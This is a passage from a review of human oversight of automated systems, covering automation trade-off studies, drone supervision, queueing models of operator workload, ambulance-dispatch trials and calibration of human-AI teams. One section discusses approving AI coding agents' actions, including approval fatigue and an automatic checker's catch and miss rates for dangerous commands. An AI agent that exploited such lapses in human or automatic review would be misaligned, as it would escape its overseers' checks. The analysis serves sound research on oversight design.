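The recovery results suggest that people who may have to take over should stay involved in carrying out decisions. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar benefit in simulated air attacks. When the computer found and identified the target but left pilots to release the weapon, they responded faster on a monitoring task than when the computer did everything.

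### The lumberjack effect and its critics

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a general version of this trade-off in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works but does more damage when it fails. Their earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies found this pattern overall.

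However, only nine of those studies measured how people coped after the automation failed completely, and 14 used students as participants. The damage seemed greatest when the computer both interpreted the situation and chose what to do. This fits poorly with Endsley and Kaber's finding that people were more aware of the situation when the computer chose.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether such data could guide the design of complex workplaces. They then tested the trade-off on licensed crews in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). The crews worked through realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator, with varying amounts of computer support. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and handling failures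 did not appear.

The most serious objection from Wickens and colleagues is that the automation in this experiment never failed. The software guided crews through their procedures, and the fault was a valve in the plant that didn't close. Software that helps people manage faults should make them better at it as long as the software keeps working. An equivalent test in ambulance dispatch would measure how staff cope when a vehicle breaks down, which would provide little evidence of whether they would notice the computer choosing the wrong patient.

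They also object that the awareness test covered which readings were important, while an operator dealing with a failure needs to know their current values. The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during failures, and it may have had too few crews to detect a real difference. In their own ratings, the crews did report more out-of-the-loop problems at higher levels of automation, which fits the lumberjack effect.

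In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each criticism and stood by their conclusion that there is little evidence for the effect in complex work. They have a point about the shortage of evidence, and Wickens and colleagues agree that the question is still open. But the nuclear experiment didn't include any failures of the automation itself, so it can't show that experienced operators are protected against them.

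### One operator and four aircraft

An operator may have to step in even when the automation is working perfectly, because orders can change, and several changes can arrive at once. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested this with 12 participants recruited for their experience with drones, flying or the military. Each supervised four simulated unmanned aircraft that had to destroy targets within set time windows. The aircraft flew themselves, but the operator had to change their plans when new threats or orders came in. Each participant did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and the other with 13, some of them in clusters of two or three within a minute.

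Three people used each of four versions of the software. The "manual" version listed the schedule in a table, and the "passive" version showed it as a coloured timeline. The "active" version also highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and suggested changes, such as asking for a target's deadline to be moved. The "super-active" version also used the timeline, but it armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action. The operator had at most 30 seconds to do so, an arrangement called management by exception.

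At the slower tempo, operators scored about the same with all four versions. At the faster tempo, operators with the active version did worst, and the other three groups did not differ significantly. The software's advice seems to have added to the workload it was supposed to reduce. Operators tried to fix possible bottlenecks 10 or 15 minutes away, many of them unlikely, and neglected urgent tasks.

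In the full report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) say that management by exception performed best on several measures but led to more strikes on friendly targets than the passive and active versions. Headquarters sometimes removed a target from the list and announced this in a chat window, and the operator then had to make sure that no aircraft attacked it. People using management by exception let through more wrong strikes even though they seemed to understand current events best when the experimenters questioned them during the mission.

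There is little evidence for the automation bias that Cummings and Mitchell suspect. The 12 participants made only eight such mistakes in total, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. The manual group also made more mistakes than the two middle groups, although its software never fired by itself. The effect of tempo was clearer, since seven of the eight mistakes came in the faster sessions.

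They conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, even if it improves overall performance, but could suit reconnaissance, where an error does less harm. This conclusion is sensible even if automation bias wasn't the cause, because a veto is only useful if the operator has read the message that makes it necessary. Sending an ambulance falls between the two, because a dispatcher can often turn the vehicle round, but the patient who should have had it has already lost time.

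Once they were overloaded, some operators concentrated on fewer aircraft while others tried to keep up with all four. One operator who handled two at a time missed three targets. Another who tried to manage all four missed six and left one aircraft circling for nearly five minutes before noticing.

### Utilisation and waiting

Organisations can use utilisation, the share of an operator's time that tasks take up, to estimate when operators will become overloaded. It equals the arrival rate of tasks multiplied by the average time each takes. A dispatcher who receives 15 calls an hour and spends two minutes on each is busy for 30 minutes of every hour, a utilisation of 0.5.

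Waiting times rise much faster than utilisation. If calls arrive at random and vary widely in length, a standard result from queueing theory is that

average wait = average handling time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation).

The table applies this formula to one dispatcher whose calls take two minutes on average.

| Calls per hour | Utilisation | Average wait before the dispatcher starts |
|---|---|---|
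| 15 | 0.50 | 2 minutes |
| 21 | 0.70 | 4.7 minutes |
| 24 | 0.80 | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 0.90 | 18 minutes |
| 29 | 0.97 | 58 minutes |

Increasing the load from 27 to 29 calls an hour more than triples the average wait. The dispatcher can't save quiet minutes for later, so a queue that forms during a busy spell can shrink only in the spare time that follows. At 29 calls an hour, that is only two minutes in each hour. At 30 calls there is no spare time, and the average wait keeps growing for as long as that rate continues.

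The formula also shows why automating half the calls may not halve the work. Suppose half of the 27 calls take one minute and half take three. If the computer handles all the short ones, the dispatcher still has 13.5 three-minute calls an hour. Utilisation falls only from 0.90 to about 0.68, and the average wait is still about six minutes.

Real dispatchers also deal with urgent interruptions, paperwork and shift changes, so researchers often simulate the work instead of relying on a formula. Nneji and Cummings (2024), in *A Systems-Theoretic Computational Model of Human Performance*, did this for a railway dispatch centre in Fort Worth, Texas, where one dispatcher handled freight trains for 12 small railways. Their program draws the timing and length of each task at random from ranges based on records, observation and interviews. It queues the tasks and records how busy the dispatcher is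 each hour. Based on earlier research, they treated utilisation above 70% as a sign of overload and below 30% as a risk of boredom and distraction.

The centre wanted to know how many more railways it could take on, so the researchers added them in steps of 12 and simulated 300 days at each step. The morning dispatcher had no time left at 36 railways, the afternoon dispatcher at 48 and the night dispatcher at 96. The researchers concluded that the morning and afternoon shifts would probably need a second dispatcher at around 18 railways. *A Workload Model for Designing & Staffing Future Transportation Network Operations* (Nneji, 2019), a related study that also covered airlines, found that the number of vehicles or railways under a dispatcher's control affected performance more than any other staffing or design choice in the model.

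These numbers apply only to this centre and depend on the assumption that new railways would generate as much work as the existing ones. The main statistical check compared six simulated days with six real ones and found no significant difference in how long dispatchers spent on calls and related tasks. With so few days, the check could have missed a fairly large error.

Nneji and Cummings found in a simulation of the centre's commuter line that automation could increase the dispatcher's workload, though it would probably stay manageable. They based the simulated changes on European observations, which suggested that automated signalling reduces the time dispatchers spend directing trains but increases the time they spend planning and talking to people. By contrast, Balfe and colleagues reported in *Impact of Automation* that participants in an experiment on complex control work felt their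 workload fall as automation increased, during both normal and disrupted periods.

Utilisation also leaves out the time before an operator realises that a task exists. In the unmanned aircraft experiment, Mitchell and colleagues measured how long aircraft waited because the operator was busy with them, because they were queuing behind another aircraft, or because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed anything. The last cause accounted for most of the waiting. A staffing model could therefore show an operator with plenty of spare time while an aircraft waits unnoticed.

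### Who should trigger a handover

Workload changes during a shift, so a fixed division of tasks will sometimes leave the operator with too much to do and sometimes with too little. Adaptive automation moves tasks between the operator and the computer as conditions change. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* explains that the operator can decide when to move a task, the computer can decide, or each can suggest a handover that the other must approve. Earlier studies had found that performance, workload and situation awareness depend on who decides and on the kind of task being moved.

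Operators may have information about the next hour that the computer lacks, which is a reason to let them decide when it should help. But the operators who most need help may be too busy to ask for it. The operator who tried to manage four aircraft sent two of them home only after the mission was badly compromised. A computer that monitored the length of the queue could have acted sooner, at the risk of leaving the operator unsure who was responsible for what. Requiring mutual approval reduces that risk but gives an already overloaded operator another request to answer.

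Which tasks the computer takes over may matter as much as who triggers the handover. Experiments prompted by the work of air traffic controllers suggest that people adapt better when the computer takes over gathering information or carrying out actions than when it takes over more demanding mental work. An ambulance service might therefore let the computer take over routine status updates automatically once the queue reaches a set length, but let dispatchers decide when it should start choosing between patients.

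### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents that write software create a new version of this problem, because they can ask for permission far more often than a person can carefully consider each request. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company made automatic checking the default for most plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of permission requests.

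That figure alone doesn't show that users were careless, for the same reason that compliance doesn't measure the quality of a dispatcher's decisions. Out of 1,000 requests, a user who approves 97% refuses 30. If 10 were dangerous, the user might have refused all of them or none. More than 30 would have to be dangerous before the approval rate proved that the user had approved one of them. Anthropic says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

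A better test is how people respond to requests known to be dangerous. According to Hyrax, a website that covered the change, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic checker stopped 937 (89%) and missed 116. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the checker's performance stayed the same. Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that its new default was safe, but the testers' decline within sessions is consistent with approval fatigue, and the approval rate alone could not have revealed it.

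Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully but approve individual requests with little scrutiny. That may be right, but users can reject a plan because they want something different, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action by their AI agents without looking closely. Developers who gave their agents more freedom did this more often. Those who reviewed the agent's code thoroughly didn't necessarily examine its actions as closely. The exception was developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes, which gave them something concrete to check before approving.

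Quick approvals can make a person's workload look lighter than it is. Suppose several agents send one person 120 requests an hour, and a proper check takes 45 seconds. Checking every request properly would put utilisation at 1.5, which is unsustainable. If the person spends five seconds on each request instead, utilisation falls to 0.17 and no queue forms. A manager who planned staffing from those five-second approvals would conclude that the person could handle several times as many agents. With 45-second checks and the 70% ceiling from the railway study, one person could handle 56 requests an hour, fewer than half of those arriving.

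## How proficiency changes what operators do

Some operators in the 1985 air-defence experiment did far better than others at the same task, which suggests that organisations could improve oversight by finding or training more proficient people. Operators can be proficient in three ways. They can be good at the task itself, such as judging which of two patients is sicker. They can know the machine's faults, such as the kinds of case it tends to misjudge. Or they can know when their own judgement is likely to be wrong.

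Operators who are skilled at the task can contribute to the decision, but to override the machine well they also need some idea of how reliable they and the machine each are in a given case. An experienced ambulance dispatcher on the first day of using a new risk score may be excellent at the job but know nothing about the score's faults.

### Skill at the task

Automation can make differences in task skill matter less. *The development of a human–computer interactive scheduling system* (1999) describes an experiment with a scheduling program whose automatic function drew on the experience of human schedulers. People who used the function finished their schedules faster, and the schedules required less machine setup time, especially in complicated situations. Results also varied less from person to person. This helps a factory with some weak schedulers, but it doesn't show that strong schedulers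 could still improve on the computer's schedule, because results would also vary less if everyone simply accepted it.

Although a tool that does the task helps people who lack skill, the right to override it is most useful to people who have something to add. In the vending-machine trial, Zhao and colleagues found that limited overrides brought the largest gains among experienced workers.

Experience can also make people reject good advice. In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury studied company IT staff who resolved technical problems by hand and with an algorithm that listed the most likely solutions. Only staff with moderate experience did significantly better with the algorithm. The least and most experienced both tended to ignore correct advice, apparently for different reasons. Novices couldn't judge whether it was right. The most experienced were best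 able to spot the algorithm's mistakes, but they trusted their own understanding of the company's systems more and felt more accountable if following the advice caused unexpected damage.

The two studies may be compatible. The limit in the vending trial may have let the company benefit from workers' experience without letting them act on every disagreement.

An allocation system may also need data on how skilled its operators are. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) ran a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where some analysts received their list of cases from a manager and others from an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. Managers had been matching complex cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm did not. The managers were using private information of a kind that a designer could probably add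 to the software.

### Learning how often the machine is wrong

Operators who practise with a machine may learn only how often it fails. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, gave 41 university students 100 trials of ten seconds each. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred and had to report a threat if any of four photographs showed a person. They could see only one of the two tasks at a time. An automated aid announced "danger" or "safe". Its "danger" announcements were right 70% of the time, and its "safe" announcements 84% of the time. Nobody told the students these rates, but they saw their results after every trial.

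In the first 25 trials, students reported a threat without checking the photographs after 29% of the danger alarms. In the last 25, they did so after 54%. The share of "safe" announcements they accepted without checking rose from 44% to 65%.

Few students behaved like the average. By the end, 16 almost always obeyed danger alarms without looking, 15 almost never did, and only 10 were in between. Schuler and Yang call the second group's behaviour "extreme disuse", but a student who checks the photographs after every alarm may be using the alarm well, as a prompt to look.

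Students' scores for detecting threats stayed flat while their tracking scores rose by almost 30%, probably because they spent more time on tracking. Obeying alarms without checking them could therefore be a reasonable choice. A correct threat report earned up to 5 points, and slower reports earned fewer, so obeying instantly would have earned at most 3.5 points per alarm on average. Checking, if it took two seconds, would have earned 4.3 points but left two seconds less for a tracking task worth up to 10 points.

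An operator who knows only that 30% of alarms are false has no reason to treat one alarm differently from the next, so it makes sense to obey them all or check them all. To choose which alarms to override, the operator has to know which kinds of case the machine gets wrong. Operators can learn this from experience only if the errors follow a pattern and somebody tells them the right answer afterwards. The air-defence recruits had both, which is how they learned to use the side of the screen as a cue.

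### Knowing which cases are too hard

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, tested whether people know when to hand a case over to an AI. In three experiments, 1,506 online workers classified photographs, with ten possible answers for each. In the first experiment, people working alone were right 71.7% of the time and the AI was right 77% of the time. Another group could delegate any photograph to the AI without seeing its answer. They knew how accurate the AI was, and earned the same for a correct answer whether it was theirs or the AI's. They were right 74.0% of the time, less often than the AI and not significantly more often than people working alone.

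In a simulation of the reverse arrangement, the AI passed a photograph to a person whenever its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people alone. This raised accuracy to 87.0%, and only three of the 146 simulated pairs did worse than the AI by itself. People could therefore improve on the AI's results, but they were bad at choosing which photographs to handle themselves.

Among the easier photographs, people sensibly delegated more often as difficulty rose. The fitted lines imply that they handed the AI about 2% of the photographs that everyone could classify alone, and 18% of those that 70% of people could. The rate didn't rise further for harder photographs, and was about 17% when only 20% of people could classify them. People's ratings of their own certainty, collected in the third experiment, showed the same pattern. People handed over the photographs they found hard,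 but they mistook many of the hardest ones for easy.

People also differ in how well they judge their own accuracy. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024), 732 people looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the chance that each person pictured was over 21. Some participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the faces. The researchers measured calibration, here meaning how closely a participant's average confidence matched their accuracy. Someone who is 80% sure on average but right 70% of the time is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

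Less able people gained more from the AI. Among people of equal ability, an increase of one standard deviation in calibration (how accurately people judged their own ability) raised the average gain by 20%. Those who gained most were bad at the task and knew it, but they were relatively uncommon because less able people also tended to misjudge their ability more.

The pattern may extend to professionals. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed 227 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays with and without AI. The AI raised their average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better improved by about 0.5 points more. This difference was no longer statistically significant when Martin measured calibration in other ways or used only cases where the radiologist had seen the patient's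 clinical history.

Being calibrated on average also isn't enough to choose good overrides. Suppose two dispatchers have the same perfect calibration score and each pick the right patient 70% of the time, while the computer is right 80% of the time on every kind of case. The first dispatcher is 70% sure of every choice, so has no reason to keep one case over another and does best by letting the computer decide them all, which gets 80% right. The second is right 90% of the time on half of the cases and 50% on the rest, and can tell which are which. If this dispatcher keeps the first half and lets the computer decide the second, together they get 85% right.

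### Controllers who chose their own flights

Experienced professionals might be better than online workers at deciding what to hand over. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) describes a simulation in which six air traffic controllers from a centre in Maastricht, with almost 15 years' experience on average, divided 104 flights between themselves and a computer. As each flight approached, its colour on the screen suggested who should handle it. For two controllers, the suggestion depended on how far the flight had to climb or descend, and for two others, on where it entered their airspace. The controllers didn't know the rule behind the suggestions, and could ignore them or change their minds later.

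Most controllers largely ignored the suggestions, though one tried to follow them. Flights spent only 23% of their time under manual control, so the controllers weren't ignoring the suggestions to keep the work for themselves. The low share of manual control is surprising because, after a short training session, the controllers had said they had very little trust in this automation.

The controllers said they decided mainly by looking at the surrounding traffic and the type of flight. They also knew the computer couldn't give an aircraft a more direct route, so they would take a flight, send it on a shortcut and hand it back, often within a minute. One controller redirected some flights to test how the automation would cope.

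The six controllers' expertise didn't make them good at monitoring the flights they had handed over to automation. They remained responsible for these flights, which were blue on the screen, but all six said they paid less attention to them. An alarm about a conflict between an automated flight and a manual one surprised one controller, who hadn't noticed the automated flight in "a sea of blue aircraft".

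The experiment can't show that the controllers made better choices than the suggested ones, because only six took part and none had to follow the suggestions. But later work in the same project gives some reason to think the suggestions were poor. Controllers largely agreed on which flights were the most and least complex, and said this depended mostly on how a flight might interact with others. They preferred an allocation rule based on these interactions to a simpler one, and the interaction-based rule was also slightly more efficient.

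### When an evaluator is watching

Operators may have reasons not to follow a machine even when they know it is probably right. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to identify objects in blurred images. After making a first choice, they saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. A human resources specialist would later score each worker, and higher scores improved the chances of a better-paid contract. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only the accuracy of their final answers. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer, and the workers knew this.

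Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible switched answers on 26.2% of images, compared with 30.5% for the other workers. They were also less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They hadn't become more selective about when to trust the AI. When Almog simulated cancelling 14% of the other group's switches at random, that group's gain from the AI fell to almost exactly the same level as the visible group's.

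The workers also knew that the specialist had instructions to judge them only on how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. They seem to have worried that switching would make them look unsure of their own judgement. They had some reason to worry, because returning workers who rated each other penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, even though they earned more by picking accurate colleagues.

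An organisation that tracks how often operators agree with the computer, perhaps to catch rubber-stamping, could therefore get more overrides and worse decisions. Almog's result also fits what the experienced IT staff said about accountability. People may override to protect their reputation, whatever they believe about the case.

### Losing a skill and never gaining it

The most discussed recent evidence for Bainbridge's warning about lost skills comes from colonoscopy. Before hospitals introduced an AI that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the procedures they did without the AI.

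*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists several published objections to reading this as a serious loss of skill. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. The number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths also did not fall significantly, although both would be expected to fall if the doctors had become worse at looking.

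Randomised experiments give clearer results but mostly test people who are learning or practising a basic skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems. Those who started with an AI assistant did worse than the others when they later had to work without it, and were less persistent. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes similar results for school mathematics and for programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. It cautions that these experiments don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

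The experiments are better evidence that decision aids can keep new operators from becoming proficient than that they make experienced operators worse. They support the worry about Allegheny County's newer child-welfare workers, who had never had to assess a report without a risk score.

Managers may not notice either problem while the machine is working. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people scored higher on logic puzzles while they could use AI than they did without it. Those who had asked the AI for help went on to solve 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Participants chose whether to ask, and the weaker ones may have asked more, so this doesn't show that the AI caused the difference.

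Using AI doesn't always reduce skill. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people with an AI assistant did not do significantly worse on a later unaided test than people without one. Within the AI groups, people who got complete answers from the assistant tended to score lower on that test. If getting complete answers caused the lower scores, a dispatcher who forms a view before seeing the recommendation should keep more skill than one who only approves it.

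### What training has achieved

*Designing Against Deskilling* also tested two ways to keep people thinking for themselves. Metacognitive feedback, which prompts people to consider how they are thinking, reduced requests for complete answers and improved later unaided performance. Offering a reward did neither. This is evidence that training can protect task skill, but not that it improves overrides.

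Simple feedback did little for self-knowledge in the second experiment by Fügener and colleagues. After each of the first 50 photographs, some participants learned whether they had been right and saw the correct answer. On the next 50, they delegated 20%, compared with 19% for participants without feedback, and were no more accurate. Berger and colleagues, by contrast, found that feedback was associated with better joint results across earlier experiments. Fifty photographs may be too few to learn from, or people may need feedback on the AI's answers as well as their own.

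Teaching people a rule changed their behaviour more. In the third experiment, the researchers advised some participants to delegate every photograph unless they were completely certain. These participants delegated 34% of photographs, compared with 13% for people without the advice, but their accuracy was only about 2 points higher, a difference that could have been due to chance. When the software applied the rule automatically, accuracy was 2.7 points higher than without the rule, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Both groups were only as accurate as the AI working alone. The rule couldn't help with hard photographs that people wrongly felt certain about.

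Another approach is to have people practise good habits before letting them choose. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, asked participants to judge the movements of ships with a machine-learning aid. At first, they had to gather a lot of evidence and use the aid often. Once they could choose, they did less of both than the training had required, but still performed better than on trials without the aid. Some of that improvement may have come from the aid itself, so it isn't clear how much the practice contributed.

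Years of experience are therefore a poor basis for deciding whose overrides to trust. Task skill determines how much an operator could add, and among people with similar skill, those who judge their own accuracy well seem to gain more from a machine. The most useful ability is probably knowing which particular judgements of one's own to doubt. Training has led people to delegate more and helped them keep their skills, but it has not yet been shown to teach this ability.

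## How the machine's uncertainty affects operators' choices

Operators who can't tell which of their own judgements to doubt might still choose better if the computer showed how likely each recommendation was to be right. Many systems display this confidence level as a percentage or a colour. The display can help only if the confidence levels match how often the computer is right and operators act on them.

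### When to follow the computer

When all mistakes are equally bad, an ideal operator follows the computer whenever its chance of being right is higher than their own. Suppose a dispatcher is 70% sure that patient B is sicker, while the computer recommends patient A with 78% confidence. The computer's odds are 78 to 22, or about 3.5 to 1 for patient A. The dispatcher's are 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1 for patient B. If the two judgements rest on unrelated evidence, dividing the first by the second gives combined odds of about 1.5 to 1 for patient A, or a 60% chance that the computer is right, so the dispatcher should follow it. If the computer's confidence were only 60%, the combined odds would favour patient B by about 1.6 to 1, and the dispatcher should override it.

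In practice, the dispatcher and the computer usually share some of their evidence. If the computer has already made full use of all the evidence the dispatcher's opinion is based on, the disagreement adds no information, and the computer's chance of being right is still 78%. An operator who has information the computer lacks therefore has more reason to override it than one who has only weighed the same facts differently.

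The rule also requires the confidence to be calibrated, meaning that the computer is right as often as its stated confidence implies. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather model, where it should rain on about 80% of the days for which a calibrated model predicts an 80% chance of rain. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. If a computer is right only 70% of the time when it displays 90% confidence, a dispatcher who would be right in 80% of those cases will defer to it when they shouldn't.

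Organisations can often use past data to correct a machine's probability estimates. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, used GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI, to estimate the chance that each of many statements was true. They sorted its estimates into 200 groups and replaced each one with the share of statements in its group that were true. A correction like this can go out of date when the cases change.

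Even a calibrated display is no help in choosing what to override if it shows the same confidence for every case.

### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

An early trial in ambulance dispatch used alerts without stated confidence. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen between September 2018 and December 2019. Every second, it estimated the chance of a cardiac arrest from the conversation so far. When the estimate crossed a threshold, the software randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or recorded the alert without showing it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were told to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately.

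Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. Yet showing dispatchers the alerts made no clear difference to how many arrests they recognised. The main comparison covered 654 calls in which the software had detected a real arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of these arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that could have been due to chance (p = 0.15). They weren't faster with the alerts either, although the software was about 20 seconds faster than they were.

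Only 17.8% of alerts were for real cardiac arrests, so dispatchers had some reason to doubt them. Blomberg and colleagues attributed the result to dispatchers not acting on the alerts. They regretted not training the dispatchers more and wanted the software to raise fewer false alarms.

The dispatchers seem to have been fairly good at choosing which alerts to disregard, though. Counting shown and hidden alerts together, they missed 54 real arrests and didn't send a full cardiac-arrest response to 1,519 false alarms. So about 3% of the alerts they passed over were real, compared with 18% of all alerts. Obeying every alert would have meant about 28 unnecessary emergency responses for each extra arrest recognised. That may well be worth it, because missing an arrest can be fatal. Comparing chances of being right isn't enough when one mistake is much worse than the other.

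The trial also had little chance of detecting a modest benefit. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests without seeing the alerts, so even recognising every arrest would have been an improvement of only 9.5 points.

Few trials followed the Danish one. In *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, Miles, Brady and colleagues (2026) reviewed 236 publications from 2013 to 2024 and noted no other randomised trial in dispatch. Fewer than 15% of the publications described a system in clinical use.

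### The Swedish ambulance trial

The Swedish trial by Spangler and colleagues is more informative about uncertainty because the software marked its recommendations as high or low confidence. It ran from February 2021 to December 2024 and covered 1,245 situations in which patients needing an ambulance outnumbered the available ambulances. When a dispatcher asked the computer to compare the patients, a random draw determined whether the screen showed its recommendation (660 situations) or the computer only stored it (585).

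The sickest patients were later identified by their National Early Warning Score, a standard scale, using ambulance crews' first measurements, such as pulse and temperature. Ties counted as correct, so choosing at random would have been right more than half the time.

| Who chose the patient | Sickest patient went first |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the recommendation | 62.5% |
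| Dispatchers with the recommendation | 68.3% |
| Computer when its confidence was high, dispatchers otherwise (estimate) | 71.8% |
| Computer in every case (estimate) | 72.2% |

Dispatchers without the recommendation beat chance by only 6.8 percentage points, and those with it by 12.6 points. Dispatchers with the recommendation followed it in 80.9% of situations. Those without it chose the patient the computer would have recommended in 54.0%, so the recommendation changed many decisions.

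The confidence marking hardly affected dispatchers' choices. They followed 81.7% of the red, high-confidence recommendations and 80.3% of the orange, low-confidence ones, a difference that could have been due to chance. Yet the computer's choice was right in 78.5% of the red cases and 67.4% of the orange ones.

Similar compliance with both colours isn't necessarily a mistake. Dispatchers were right 62.5% of the time by themselves, so one with no particular reason to disagree should have followed even the orange recommendations. But a dispatcher who was 72% sure that the other patient was the right choice had better grounds for overriding orange than red. Overrides should therefore have been more common in orange cases than in red ones, but the difference was very small.

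This reduced accuracy because nearly all the harm came from overriding red recommendations. Following every recommendation would have raised accuracy by 3.9 points, and following just the red ones would have raised it by 3.5. Dispatchers overrode red about 50 times, for a net loss of about 23 correct decisions, and orange about 75 times, for a net loss of only about three (estimates calculated from the published percentages).

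The colours may have had so little effect because they didn't show how much more reliable red was. Dispatchers could have learned this only by finding out afterwards which patients had been sicker. Spangler and colleagues found no clear change in compliance over nearly four years, so dispatchers don't seem to have learned the difference from using the system.

### What the Swedish figures mean for the three views

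Those who favor giving dispatchers the final say can reply that the trial left out many of their best cases. Dispatchers had already set aside patients whose priority depended on location or conditions at the scene, so the results don't show how well they use that kind of private information. The early warning score may also miss some of what makes an ambulance urgent. Still, dispatchers conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls, and their overrides on balance made the choice of patient worse as measured by that score.

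People with the computer did better than people alone but apparently worse than the computer alone, as in many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. This supports the critics, but it doesn't mean the ambulance service could do without dispatchers, because somebody had to pick out the situations that the computer wasn't equipped to rank.

The estimate of 71.8% is encouraging for proposals to send people only the cases where they add most. Letting the computer decide the red cases would have achieved most of the possible gain while leaving more than half of the decisions to dispatchers. But the dispatchers were no more accurate than the computer on the orange cases, so a deferral rule based on accuracy alone wouldn't have sent them those cases either. The better argument for leaving orange cases to dispatchers is that it would have reduced accuracy only slightly and kept a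 person involved in case they knew something important.

These findings depend on a fragile result. The main effect was barely significant (p = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random seed used to fill in missing measurements can make it gain or lose significance. They stopped short of their planned 1,500 situations because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. They also decided only after the trial to estimate the effects of full compliance and of combining the computer's red choices with dispatchers' orange ones.

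Some dispatchers may have tried to get round the randomisation by repeating a comparison when no recommendation appeared. In 350 of the 1,845 original comparisons, a dispatcher ran another comparison involving the same patients before any ambulance left. Of these 350, 200 had started in the control group, which received no recommendation, and that is more than chance would readily explain. The researchers excluded the repeated comparisons, and the patients in the two groups remained similar, so this probably didn't distort the result much.

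The trial also covered only low-priority patients, in two regions where nurses answer the calls. It can't show whether the same software would help with patients in immediate danger, or in centres whose call-takers have less medical training.

### When people respond to confidence

Other experiments have found a stronger response to displayed confidence. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that in breast cancer diagnosis, low confidence reduced people's trust in the AI and their agreement with it, and increased the time they took to make a diagnosis. High confidence increased trust slightly.

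Relying less on recommendations when the AI is uncertain doesn't always improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but made no better decisions overall. They also struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence was low, so relying on their own judgment there didn't help. The Swedish dispatchers might have had the same problem if they had overridden more of the orange recommendations.

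High confidence from an AI can also make people careless. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found only two studies that had tested displays of the AI's certainty. In one, clinicians' diagnoses improved overall but got worse when the AI's certainty was high, possibly because of automation bias.

Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite problem in their fact-checking experiment, where people underused confident predictions. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and could search online. They saw the AI's calibrated estimate of the chance that each statement was true. When the estimate was 50%, which gave no help, people were right 62% of the time. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it. They did worse mainly because they were too confident in their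 own information, although they also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was 100% than when it was 50%.

In the second stage, Agarwal and colleagues tested five arrangements on another 2,000 people.

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
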